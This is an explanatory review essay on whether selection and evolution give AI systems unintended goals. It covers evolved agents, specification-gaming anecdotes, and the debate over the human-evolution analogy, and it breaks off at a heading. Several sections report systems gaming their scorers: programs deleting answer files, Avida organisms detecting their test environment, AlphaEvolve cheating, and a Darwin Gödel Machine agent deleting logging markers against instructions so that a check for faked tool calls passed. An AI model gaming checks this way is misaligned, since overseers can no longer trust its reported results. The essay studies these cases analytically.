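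The 2024 study also used a world that was easy to survive in, with the energy cost of movement set low enough that none of ten test runs died out in the first million steps. At one and a half times that cost, half the runs died out, and at twice the cost all of them did. At these higher costs, wasteful likings might disappear, or the whole population might die out.

More importantly, the researchers decided what a reward could be about, as Singh and colleagues had. The 2024 agents could come to like or dislike only food and effort. The 2025 agents could also respond to the sight of prey and predators, or pits in their place, but no mutation could have given them a taste for corners or for collecting food without eating it. The researchers did not specify the positive reward for effort, but their design allowed only a small number of such surprises.

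Ackley and Littman's evaluation network allowed more, since it could attach a value to anything the agent could see. But Batali and Grundy (1996) point out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that the network also received the agent's health and energy directly, and these determined which agents died and which reproduced. Batali and Grundy wrote a fitness function but gave their agents no such hints. In abstract worlds with 16 states and four actions, evolution had to discover which states were good. The evaluators it produced were often fairly accurate but had systematic distortions, many of which improved the agents' behaviour. Useful distortions can therefore evolve even when nobody has listed the things an agent might value.

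### Foraging trips with no reward at all

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) went further in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* and removed reward altogether. Each agent had its own neural network, which it passed to its offspring with random mutations. The agents did not learn, and Aaron Walsman, who led the study at Harvard's Kempner Institute, told John (2026) in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* that mutation was the only way an agent could change. The largest worlds held more than 60,000 agents at once.

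The agents needed water, energy and biomass, the material from which they made offspring. The total amount of biomass never changed. In the beach world, agents on dry land soon died of thirst, while those in the sea multiplied. Some of them wandered ashore, failed to find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on land. Over many generations, this drained the sea of biomass. In one run where agents had no sense of direction, nearly all the biomass was on land after 125,000 steps, and the last agent died around step 185,000.

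Other agents had a compass that showed which way they were facing. About 150,000 steps into a run with the same terrain, some of them began to walk inland, eat the biomass that earlier agents had left there and return to the water. Within another 50,000 steps, they had cleared the beach. Bejjani and colleagues call this behavior mining, and they counted it as evolved when the biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak.

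| Size of world (cells) | Runs with mining, compass | Runs with mining, no compass |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Four runs per cell is a small sample, so the researchers added 192 runs at two of these sizes. At any given time, mining was about six times as likely to appear in a 512 × 512 world as in a 128 × 128 one, and having a compass made mining about 35 times as likely to appear. Larger populations produce more mutations and are less likely to die out before a useful one appears. Walsman told John that a large population has time to recover from an early disaster.

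In another set of worlds, covered by sea, agents could attack each other and eat what the victim had been carrying. In the largest of these worlds, agents that could see attacked on about 1.5% of steps and killed 0.73 agents per attack. Blind agents attacked more often, on 6.5% of steps, but killed only 0.24 agents per attack. The difference suggests that the sighted agents evolved skilled hunting, but the kill rate is not a clean measure of skill, because some blind populations in smaller worlds killed just as efficiently. Bejjani and colleagues found that this sometimes happened when agents had packed into a cluster, where an attack could hardly miss.

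Nobody wrote "go inland, eat and come back" into these worlds, so mining is an unwritten behaviour, but it may not involve an unwritten goal. The networks had no memory and no part that rated outcomes. They turned what an agent sensed at that moment directly into probabilities for its next action. An agent with a compass could sense how much water and biomass it was carrying and which way it was facing, so a fixed rule such as "face inland when full of water and face the sea when short of it" would be enough to produce the whole trip.

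The results from other terrains fit a rule of this kind. Agents with a compass took up mining in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads to water. They did so in three of four runs beside a channel and two of four around a lake, where no single direction always leads to water. Bejjani and colleagues suggest this explanation. An agent that wanted water and could work out how to reach it should have less trouble around a lake than these agents did, but they could not detect water beyond the square they stood on, so the comparison can't show what they would have done with better senses.

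Kanagawa and Doya's agents at least contain an evaluator that a researcher could alter. Blocking the Kempner agents' usual way back to the sea would be a fair test only if the agents could see water at a distance and remember where they had been.

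## Case reports of evolved systems that met the score and missed the purpose

Bejjani and colleagues' foragers had no written score to exploit. Engineers who use artificial evolution usually write one, and according to Lehman and colleagues, many of them have a story about a run that produced a useless design with a superb score. Until 2018, most of these stories circulated only by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues asked for them on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. The people who had seen the events were co-authors.

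### What evolved and why it scored well

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with a small neural network driving the joints. He wanted them to walk, so he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures that evolved were tall and rigid, and they fell over. When a rigid pole 10 metres tall topples, its centre moves 5 metres sideways, which averages half a metre per second without taking a step. Some creatures also somersaulted, which carried them further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the scoring started.

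Peter Krcah later tried to breed jumpers and found that fixing one loophole can open another. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced motionless towers. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times as well as before. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and they kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

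GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software and scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted. In another experiment, the scoring code compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate full marks. The researchers dealt with such cases by changing how candidates were scored or forbidding certain actions.

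A loophole can also lie in the simulator. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved to have only a few cells. In one large step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected contact and pushed them out with a strong upward force. The robots used the energy this added to vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator set its time step.

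Evolution can also exploit loopholes in physical hardware. In *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the 2018 collection, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell how Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that would generate a steady 25 kHz signal without capacitors. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its output fluctuating rapidly. It was a radio receiver, amplifying signals from nearby computers that happened to be stable during the two milliseconds of sampling used to score it.

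In another case from the 2018 collection, Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues wanted networks that could learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison. They changed the answers every generation so that evolution couldn't build them in. The best networks ignored almost everything they sensed. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could eat correctly by doing the opposite of whatever had last worked. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

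Charles Ofria used *Avida*, the world of self-copying programs, to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to keep them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the run, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. A mutant that didn't copy itself in the test was not faster than its parent, so it survived and went back to copying quickly in the main world.

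Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main world. The copying rates kept rising, though less easily. Organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so a mutant that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each family line in the main world and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

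### What a collection of surprises can show

These stories were chosen for being surprising, and none comes with a count of the runs that went as planned, so they can't show how often loopholes appear. The published literature may have the opposite bias, because researchers usually fix a loophole, repeat the experiment and describe only the final version. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners to find out how common such surprises are.

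Dharna and colleagues' sequel has the same limit. It contains 26 cases from across machine learning, 16 of them new, and concludes that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI", which hand-picked cases can't establish. They can support another of its conclusions, that such exploits don't depend on one training method, because that needs only a few good examples. For example, in the 2018 collection, a simulated six-legged robot that evolved to move without using its feet walked upside down on its elbows. Later, a humanoid trained by reinforcement learning fell over and slid along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground.

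### Whether any case shows an unwritten goal

Most of these systems satisfied the score as it was written. Sims's score counted speed, and his creatures got it by toppling over. The empty list passed the tests. A badly written score is enough to explain such results, without supposing that the system acquired a new goal. Several of the systems had hardly anything in them that could have a goal. A toppling creature, for example, moves much as a falling tree does. The program that deleted the answer files gave its rivals the same perfect score, so the deletion didn't help it outcompete them.

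A simple rule to stop copying when certain inputs arrive could produce the behaviour of Ofria's organisms, even though they look more like agents with a secret purpose. Dharna and colleagues write of their "understanding of the test". Copying was not a hidden goal either, since Avida is built out of programs that copy themselves. Ofria had added a second requirement that conflicted with copying, and the organisms satisfied both.

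The story is unsettling because his first repair failed. Getting around a new obstacle is one of the better signs of a goal when an individual changes its own route. Here, the population changed over generations as mutation produced new variants and some got past the filter, so no organism had to notice that the test had changed.

Ellefsen's networks are closer to the forager that loves lamps. Alternation was a proxy that matched correct eating until the experimenters shuffled the objects. A network might have come to value alternation for its own sake, but the behavior looks more like a routine because the rule is so simple: reverse the last result. To show that a network valued alternation, someone would have to find one that gave up food, or took some new action, to keep alternating.

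One case does involve an outcome that isn't part of the score. Evolved computer programs often accumulate junk code that does nothing, because the junk protects their offspring from mutation. If a program has 20 working instructions and no junk, every mutation hits a working instruction. Adding 180 junk instructions reduces that to one in ten. Bloated programs therefore leave more undamaged copies, even though they score no better. Similarly, when researchers let the mutation rate itself evolve, it fell to zero, which helped in the short run but stopped further progress.

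Lehman and colleagues say that evolution has its own "agenda" here, distinct from the programmer's. This is a useful metaphor for selection, and it matches the earlier mathematical result that selection favours programs that mutations are less likely to break. But although the designers never specified bloat, there is no sign that a bloated program pursues it by protecting its junk code or replacing any that is lost.

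So none of these cases passes the tests for an unwritten goal, but hardly anyone was running those tests. An engineer who finds a loophole wants to close it and continue the project, not move the creature to a new environment to see what it seeks there. Such goals are also easy to miss because the stories were collected from designers' reports of surprises. The designers of the light-loving forager, for example, would have nothing surprising to report as long as food grew under lamps.

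### When a language model writes the mutations

Many newer systems use a language model to write the mutations, as in the reward searches described earlier. Google DeepMind's *FunSearch* and *AlphaEvolve* both work this way and have found new mathematical results. A language model can make a large, sensible edit in one step, which also makes elaborate exploits easier to reach. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that the system once found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match.

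*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve. For instance, a scorer might test whether a function is positive by checking only certain points, and a function that dips below zero between them would pass. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that such exploits were a frequent problem. One user said that the system had made a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length" for it. A second AI system reviewed each experiment's set-up beforehand and caught many familiar loopholes, but others emerged during the runs.

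The language model that writes the programs can break a restriction that its instructions don't mention. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes an attempt to evolve rules for which parts of a text a language model should keep in its limited working memory. Two evolved rules kept everything. The scorer didn't check how much they kept, and the researchers discovered the problem only when they added a probe that listed the retained items. They made the scorer enforce the limit, corrected both programs and tested them again. In a later run, a high score came from a change to code that was supposed to be off limits. The software didn't enforce that restriction, and its standard instructions to the language model didn't mention it.

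### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a better place to look for a goal than an evolved memory rule, because it evolves AI agents that plan and carry out work. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a single coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring high scorers with few offspring. The agent studies records of its own performance, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new version takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20% at the start.

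That improvement probably did not come from exploiting the test's scoring, since such a trick would be unlikely to help on another test. The same agent solved 28.9% of the tasks in a different coding test that had played no part in its evolution, while the original agent solved 14.2%.

The gaming occurred in a separate run, in which Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its results. In one example it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code put markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own writing, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could earn up to two points on each, one for avoiding imitations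 and another for using real tools throughout.

One agent averaged 1.67 points, partly because earlier changes had improved the logging and removed imaginary tool calls from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two rounds of changes by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The check then had nothing to detect, although the fault remained. An agent that had solved the problem would have received the same score, but the deletion is clearly visible in the archive, which records every modification.

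This is loophole exploitation again, since the score rewarded an absence of markers. It is less clear whether the agent was trying to fool the check. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from it, and a comment in the agent's new code describes the change as a switch to a more structured log. An edit made purely for tidiness would have earned the same score and also survived. But Zhang and colleagues found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the checking code, which suggests that some of them used what they read. Determining whether language models act to please a grader requires direct tests on the models.

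Even a deliberate attempt to game a check would not show that evolution had given the agent a new goal. The language model inside the agents did not change, so any inclination to game a check could have come from its original training. Selection could change only the code around the model, including the instructions the code gives it. If an unwritten goal did arise in that code, people might well be able to read it.

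### Counting the exploits

Reports from 2026 also supply some of the counts missing from the collections of anecdotes. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks, all using the same language model, and checked whether the best program from each run had done its job.

| Task | What the faulty winners did | Runs with such a winner |
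|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | Left out most of the transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Broadcasting data between computers | Sent none of the data | 2 of 113 |
| Broadcasting data between computers | Misreported the cost | 2 of 113 |
| Running a language model service | Left most requests unanswered | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles into a square | None found | 0 of 120 |
| Spreading points in a triangle | None found | 0 of 120 |

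The rate of faulty winners ranged from zero to 18%, and the two tasks with none were those whose scorers checked the output properly. This suggests that how often loopholes appear depends heavily on the scorer, so there may be no single rate for artificial evolution as a whole. The counts cover only the faults Oved and colleagues looked for.

Rare exploits can still have a large effect. One scheduling program placed 3 of its 300 transactions and scored about five times as well as the best program found by sampling without evolution. With such programs removed, that advantage shrank to 2%. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one inflated score can dominate the selection of parents and spread the exploit through the population. Something like this happened in the worst scheduling run, where the 69 top-scoring programs all used the same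 exploit. That paper's system, *Vesper*, has a second AI agent read each candidate's code and bars programs suspected of exploiting the score from becoming parents.

An audit like this works because everyone agrees on what a complete schedule looks like, so a program can check thousands of candidates for missing transactions. Nobody has an equivalent check for unwritten goals, and such a check would also have to cover winning candidates that behave well.

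## Evidence from natural evolution and from animal breeding

Few systems evolved on computers are complex enough to test for a goal. Natural evolution produced humans, who make plans, talk about what they want, and know what selection favoured in their ancestors. Nobody wrote a fitness function for humans, so their goals don't count as unwritten in the strict sense, but they can show whether selecting for one outcome can produce a creature that pursues another. Animal breeding is closer to artificial evolution, because breeders choose what to select for.

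### The argument from human beings

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, make the strongest recent version of the argument. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that advanced AI may acquire goals its makers never intended, and an online supplement develops the comparison with evolution. According to its page *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, prehistoric people who pursued hot meals, sharper axes, popular friends and attractive mates left more descendants than people who lazed around. Selection could in principle have produced a single drive to have descendants, with meals and axes as means to that end. Instead, people have a separate desire for hot meals. Such desires served reproduction well enough until people became clever enough to invent birth control.

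Another page of the supplement, *A lot of people want kids*, argues that although many people want children, hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. People compete for promotions and university places far more than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. Births per woman fell in every region of the world between 1950 and 2023. In the most industrialised regions, they fell from roughly three or four to two or fewer while incomes rose several times over. Without migration, a population needs about 2.1 births per woman to stay the same size, so at 1.5 births each generation is nearly 30% smaller than the last.

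Having fewer children can raise a person's fitness if each child is then more likely to survive and have a large family. But where fertility stays below 2.1 births per woman for several generations, the children of small families are not having enough children to compensate.

Contraception separates sex from reproduction, much as leaving the lamps on and growing the food in the dark separated light from food. People who use contraception still want sex. They use it because they know sex can lead to pregnancy, so their desire doesn't depend on a mistake about where babies come from. They also aren't repeating an old routine, because people had to invent new ways to have sex without reproducing. This makes the human desire for sex much better evidence of a goal than anything the evolved programs did.

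Yudkowsky and Soares expect the gap to widen as technology improves. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery, prevents every illness and leaves the personality unchanged. They think most parents would eventually want it for their children, which suggests that parents care about their children and not about DNA. Soares (2022) had already argued in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that parents would still love children who gave up their genomes.

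*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay responding to the book, objects that selection spreads heritable traits, whatever molecule carries them. If selection favoured DNA molecules as such, animals should pack spare copies of their genome into every cell, since this would burden them very little, but they generally don't. On this view, treated children who could still pass on their parents' traits would count as a reproductive success. The objection works well against the thought experiment, but it does not explain the lack of interest in sperm banks, where a donor's traits and DNA would spread together.

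### Carrying out adaptations

By the early 1990s, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides had described the general pattern that organisms carry out adaptations and do not calculate fitness. An adaptation is an inherited mechanism that spread because it increased reproduction in past conditions. For example, the taste for sugar once led people to ripe fruit, but because it responds to sweetness, it now also leads them to drinks with no calories.

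Yudkowsky (2007), in *Thou Art Godshatter*, asks why evolution didn't produce creatures that care only about their genetic fitness. Such creatures would have sex only to reproduce, and never with birth control. Part of his answer is that the concept of genetic fitness is less than two centuries old, so no ancestral brain could have used it to choose between actions. A related reason, from the economic models described earlier, is that a creature with incomplete information does better with some built-in tastes.

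If organisms work this way, each mechanism should stop serving fitness separately, when its trigger occurs without the benefit that used to come with it. Sweeteners provide a sweet taste without the nutrition, and contraception allows sex without children, but neither affects a parent's attachment to a baby. An evolved system may therefore have many goals, most of which still match the score used to select it, rather than one wrong goal in place of the right one.

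Humans carry out evolved adaptations, but they can plan flexibly in doing so, unlike a moth that circles a lamp. For example, a person may spend years training as a chef out of a love of food. That love is at least partly inherited, but the plan isn't, and no ancestor ever followed it.

### Whether human numbers count as success

There are now more than eight billion people. Jacob Cannell (2023) argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment* that this makes humans a great success by evolution's measure, with a score more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. On this argument, many individuals can use contraception without undermining that success, which required only that enough of evolution's mechanisms work in enough people. Katja Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, likewise finds humans "weirdly aligned with natural selection".

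Commenters on Cannell's essay reply that selection increases the share of a population that carries a gene, not the number of individuals, and that the share can rise while the number falls. Yudkowsky writes in Read the Sequences, a collection of his essays, that gene frequencies "don't increase or decrease according to how much the gene helps the species". For example, a gene could give its carriers 10% more offspring than their neighbours but cut everyone's reproduction by 10% when half the population carries it and by 20% when everybody does. When half the population carries it, carriers leave 0.99 offspring each and non-carriers leave 0.90, so the gene's share rises to 52% while the population shrinks by more than 5%. The gene keeps spreading until everyone has it, and the population then shrinks by 12% in every generation.

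Cannell answers that his argument doesn't depend on the exact measure. The AI failure that people worry about is total, and its evolutionary counterpart would be a species that became so intelligent that it stopped reproducing and died out. He points out that nobody has found signs of intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly died out, or ruined cities built by early relatives of the elephant. But their absence would be reassuring only if other species had become that intelligent and survived, and there is no sign that any did.

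*The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that a stronger drive to reproduce might have produced fewer people in the end, because people with other interests built the industries that let the population grow. This is possible, though one commenter doubts anyone could measure it.

The size of the human population can help show how much harm an unwritten goal does, but not whether the goal exists. Selection may eventually correct the mismatch between human desires and reproductive success, since people who want large families leave more descendants and some of that desire may be heritable. But that would take many generations, and people invent new ways to satisfy their desires much faster.

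### Genomes and lifetimes

Quintin Pope and Steven Byrnes, who both write about AI alignment, accept that human values differ from genetic fitness but deny that this tells us much about ordinary AI training. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (a "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well), Pope (2023) points out that evolution involves learning at two levels. Selection changes the genome, which sets up a brain and its rewards, and the brain then learns from scratch. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection makes one. Selection can't intervene during a child's life if the child is learning to want the wrong thing, whereas training a neural network changes the network directly after every batch of examples.

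Pope also rejects the usual description of modern people as a system trained in one environment and then deployed in another. People keep learning all their lives, so someone who grew up on the savannah and someone who grew up beside an ice cream shop are products of two separate training runs, which used the same learning process but different experiences.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) sets three conditions for the comparison with evolution to hold. An automated search has to find the AI's inner algorithm, the search has to design that algorithm rather than only adjust a few settings, and the algorithm has to be able to solve problems without the search still running. He argues that at least one condition will fail, probably the third, because an advanced AI may have to keep learning while it works on a problem, as people do. He also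 expects engineers to write the learning algorithm themselves, just as they designed aircraft instead of breeding them. In support, he pointed out that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, but by 2026 researchers were using language models to evolve an agent's learning rule. He prefers to compare the genome with the training code, a person's lifetime of learning with a training run, and the adult with the trained network, which puts engineers in the place of evolution.

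Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, replaces evolution with a fictional designer who gives people a set of innate drives and leaves them to learn. She includes a liking for sweet things and an urge to explore, which are sensible choices for the world she knows, but she doesn't foresee that these drives will lead people to soft drinks and video games. People who write reward functions for AI are in her position, so the problem remains even without natural selection.

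Quintin Pope argues that nobody should cite evolution when predicting AI, because once we understand the mechanism behind the human case and see that AI training lacks it, we can learn nothing more from that case. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. This objection supports using human evolution as weak evidence, but it does not refute Pope's description of how evolution and AI training differ.

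Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but draw the opposite lesson. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they note that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and has to specify a whole brain. Genes that made people care about their friends were a simple way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent adjusts billions of settings directly and has room for a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so it could produce friendly behaviour without friendliness. On this argument, finer control over behaviour doesn't give designers finer control over goals. They call their picture of what language models contain a "wild guess", and tests on the models themselves would be better evidence than either side's reading of the genome.

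### A concept that no ancestor had

Selection can only favour a trait that some individuals have and others lack. No ancestral human had the concept of gene copies, so none valued gene copies, and selection could not favour valuing them. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that a genome probably could not encode the concept at all, and concludes that evolution's failure to instil it is very weak evidence about training a network. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* (2026) contrasts early humans with language models, which can define genetic fitness on request and describe what people would want from an ideal companion animal. Training can therefore strengthen a link between such a concept and the model's behaviour, which selection could not do for early humans.

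Having a concept doesn't mean valuing what it describes. People have understood natural selection for more than 150 years, and very few have made copying their genes a goal. The essay on selective breeding grants that language models can likewise understand what their developers intend without adopting it. But people already had their desires when they learned about genes, and nothing rewarded them for acting on the new idea. The human case therefore can't show what would happen to a model that learns early in training what its developers want and is then rewarded for acting on it.

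### If the AI really is evolved

Pope describes how one could repeat the human mismatch by creating a learner whose reward doesn't refer to human objectives, giving it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and letting it run unsupervised. He considers this an absurd way to build an AI. Yet Kanagawa and Doya's simulated worlds of birth and death follow much of this procedure. Their agents inherited a reward whose weights nobody had set, and learned from it with no one intervening. Each generation had only about 30,000 steps, far short of a billion, but some of the agents still came to find wasted effort rewarding.

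The objection about genomes and lifetimes therefore applies to AI trained directly by gradient descent, but mostly does not apply to an AI that evolves an inherited reward and then learns. It still applies to the language model inside a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, because gradient descent shaped that model before selection began.

Whether the missing concept matters depends on what the evolved agents can represent. The prey in Kanagawa and Doya's second study could see food and predators but had no concept of offspring, so selection couldn't have made them value offspring directly. An evolved agent built on a language model, however, can read a description of its own fitness function. Cannell's point about numbers applies to both kinds of AI because it concerns how to judge the result, not how the system arose.

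Human evolution also happened only once. Billions of people provide evidence about how individuals learn, but they share nearly all their genes and don't count as separate outcomes of selection. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that rerunning evolution from around the level of jellyfish would almost certainly give different results. One case is enough to show that selection can produce a creature with goals other than the one selection favoured, and *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this. But one case can't show how often that happens. The essay compares using evolution to judge AI trained by gradient descent to estimating one war's casualties from the average for all wars when reports from that war are available. There is less direct evidence about evolved AI, so the human case deserves more weight there.

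### Breeding hens for eggs

Breeders decide which animals reproduce and what conditions they live in, whereas nobody chose either for early humans. The essay on selective breeding uses dogs as its main example. People bred dogs for how they behaved around people, and many modern breeds hardly ever attack anyone unprovoked. Experiments on laying hens provide better measurements and show that a simple criterion like "more eggs" can leave out something important.

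Egg farms often keep several hens in one cage, where they may peck each other, sometimes fatally. Farmers trim the hens' beaks to limit the damage. A breeder who wants more eggs might breed from the hens that lay the most. But how many eggs a hen lays depends partly on her cage-mates, and a hen that drives the others away from the food may lay more eggs while causing them to lay fewer.

Suppose each hen in a peaceful cage of four lays 250 eggs a year. A bully lays 20 more than she otherwise would and makes each of her cage-mates lay 40 fewer.

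| Bullies in the cage | Eggs per bully | Eggs per peaceful hen | Eggs from the cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 250 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 270 | 210 | 900 |
| 2 | 230 | 170 | 800 |
| 3 | 190 | 130 | 700 |
| 4 | 150 | – | 600 |

Two breeders can both select hens by egg count and end up with birds that behave differently. In every cage that mixes bullies with peaceful hens, the best layer is a bully. If daughters take after their mothers, a breeder who keeps picking the best hen from each cage will end up with only bullies, which lay 150 eggs each. A breeder who picks the best cages instead will end up with peaceful hens that lay 250.

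In 1982, the geneticist William Muir began testing selection by cage on a line of White Leghorn chickens. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes the experiment. He housed hens with the same father together in a cage and kept or rejected each family as a group. For comparison, he maintained an unselected line of about the same size in single cages.

| Selected line in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
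|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival in the year | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. By the sixth, the selected hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens housed alone, of which 9.1% died in a year. Muir concluded that selection by group might have made beak-trimming unnecessary.

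Most of the extra eggs came from hens surviving longer. If the hens had still laid 0.52 eggs a day but survived for 348 days, each would have produced about 181 eggs, which accounts for about 90 of the 146 gained.

Muir's experiment is direct evidence that choosing hens by cage can greatly reduce deaths. It had no line bred from the best individual layers, so the claim that choosing by individual makes hens more aggressive needs other support, such as the reasoning in the example above. The unselected hens lived alone, so comparing them with the selected hens doesn't rule out that some change in the shared cages, such as better management, helped the later generations. However, better management alone is unlikely to explain a fall in deaths from 68% to 8.8%.

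Muir also didn't test whether hens pecked for the sake of pecking. They might have pecked to get food or in response to crowding. Nobody had asked for the pecking, but his figures on deaths and eggs don't show that it was a goal.

### The unit that gets the score

The designer of a fitness function needs to choose both what to measure and whose performance to measure. Breeders who select the individual hens that lay the most eggs favour bullies, while breeders who select the most productive cages favour peaceful birds. The same choice arises in artificial evolution whenever candidates can affect each other's scores. If trading programs share a market and the designer copies whichever earns the most, a program that profits by sabotaging the others will spread, even if total earnings fall.

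Wild animals rarely evolve restraint for the good of the group. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* considers foxes that limit their own breeding to avoid running out of rabbits. Foxes that don't hold back leave more cubs and still benefit from the others' restraint, and the essay argues that the gain to the group is unlikely to outweigh this advantage under realistic conditions. A breeder, however, can impose selection between groups by rejecting whole cages of animals.

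Muir's cages also held sisters or half-sisters. A gene that made a hen gentler therefore tended to help cagemates that also carried it, and families differed more than random groups would have. A designer who scores random teams of unrelated programs would lose much of this advantage, because most teams would contain a similar mixture. Filling each team with copies of one program avoids this problem. In the example above, four bullies lay 600 eggs and four peaceful hens lay 1,000, so the better bird can be identified from the cage's score.

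Scoring by group gives breeders less data to select on, since a thousand hens in cages of ten yield only a hundred scores. A poor layer can also breed because her cage-mates laid well. Group scoring also rewards anything that raises the group's total, which for AI agents might include covering up each other's mistakes.

Scoring each candidate alone avoids rewarding bullies but can't detect them. A hen in a single cage has nobody to peck, so selection there might leave aggression unchanged or even raise it, and the breeder would find out only after putting the birds together. Craig and Muir (1996) compared the group-selected hens with an unselected stock and a commercial strain, keeping hens of all three kinds both alone and twelve to a cage, with their beaks intact. According to the poultry trade report *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments* (WATTAgNet),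 commercial breeders now place groups of birds from the same father on different farms and in different types of housing, because some families do about equally well everywhere while others don't. They also measure several traits, because a hen with perfect feathers may still panic at the sight of a stranger.

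## Tests on language models shaped by selection and by gradient training

Engineers train a language model with an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside it at once, whereas a breeder chooses which hens reproduce but can't adjust their brains. The trained model can also act on what it reads about the people and programs that judge it, so researchers can test its goals in ways that would make no sense for a toppling creature or a forager made of reflexes.

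### How training shapes a language model

Training usually has several stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word in a large amount of human text, and gradient descent adjusts its weights (connection strengths) to make the right word more likely. Engineers then train it on examples of how a helpful assistant behaves. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader is often a program that runs software tests or checks an answer.

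Training affects everything the model writes in an attempt, including the reasoning before its answer. Suppose a model tries a coding problem eight times. In two attempts it begins by working out what the tests probably check, and both pass. In the other six it goes straight to solving the problem, and three pass. A common method subtracts the group's average score, here 0.625, from each attempt's score, so a pass counts as +0.375 and a failure as −0.625. The two attempts that began with the tests average +0.375, and the other six average −0.125. Training will therefore make reasoning about tests more common, even if the grader never reads it.

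This resembles selection as the Price equation describes it, since a habit spreads because it correlates with a high score. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing language models in these terms. A cognitive pattern is any computation inside the model that influences its behavior, and patterns gain or lose influence during training.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for reinforcement learning that closely resembles the one biologists use for competing variants. A response's probability changes in proportion to its current probability times a term that acts as its fitness. But that term also includes the effect of training on other responses and other prompts. All of a model's responses come from the same weights, so rewarding one answer can make a different answer to a different question more likely,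 whereas an animal that breeds doesn't change the animals in a separate population.

The source of variation differs too. Mutation is random, while a model's attempts come from habits it already has, and training can't reward a strategy the model never tries. Chance still affects which strategy training favours. When Geodesic simulated two equally rewarded strategies that started equally common, runs with small batches of attempts ended up favouring different ones. Whichever strategy the model happened to sample in the first few steps got a head start, which further training enlarged.

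### Competent agents with the wrong goal

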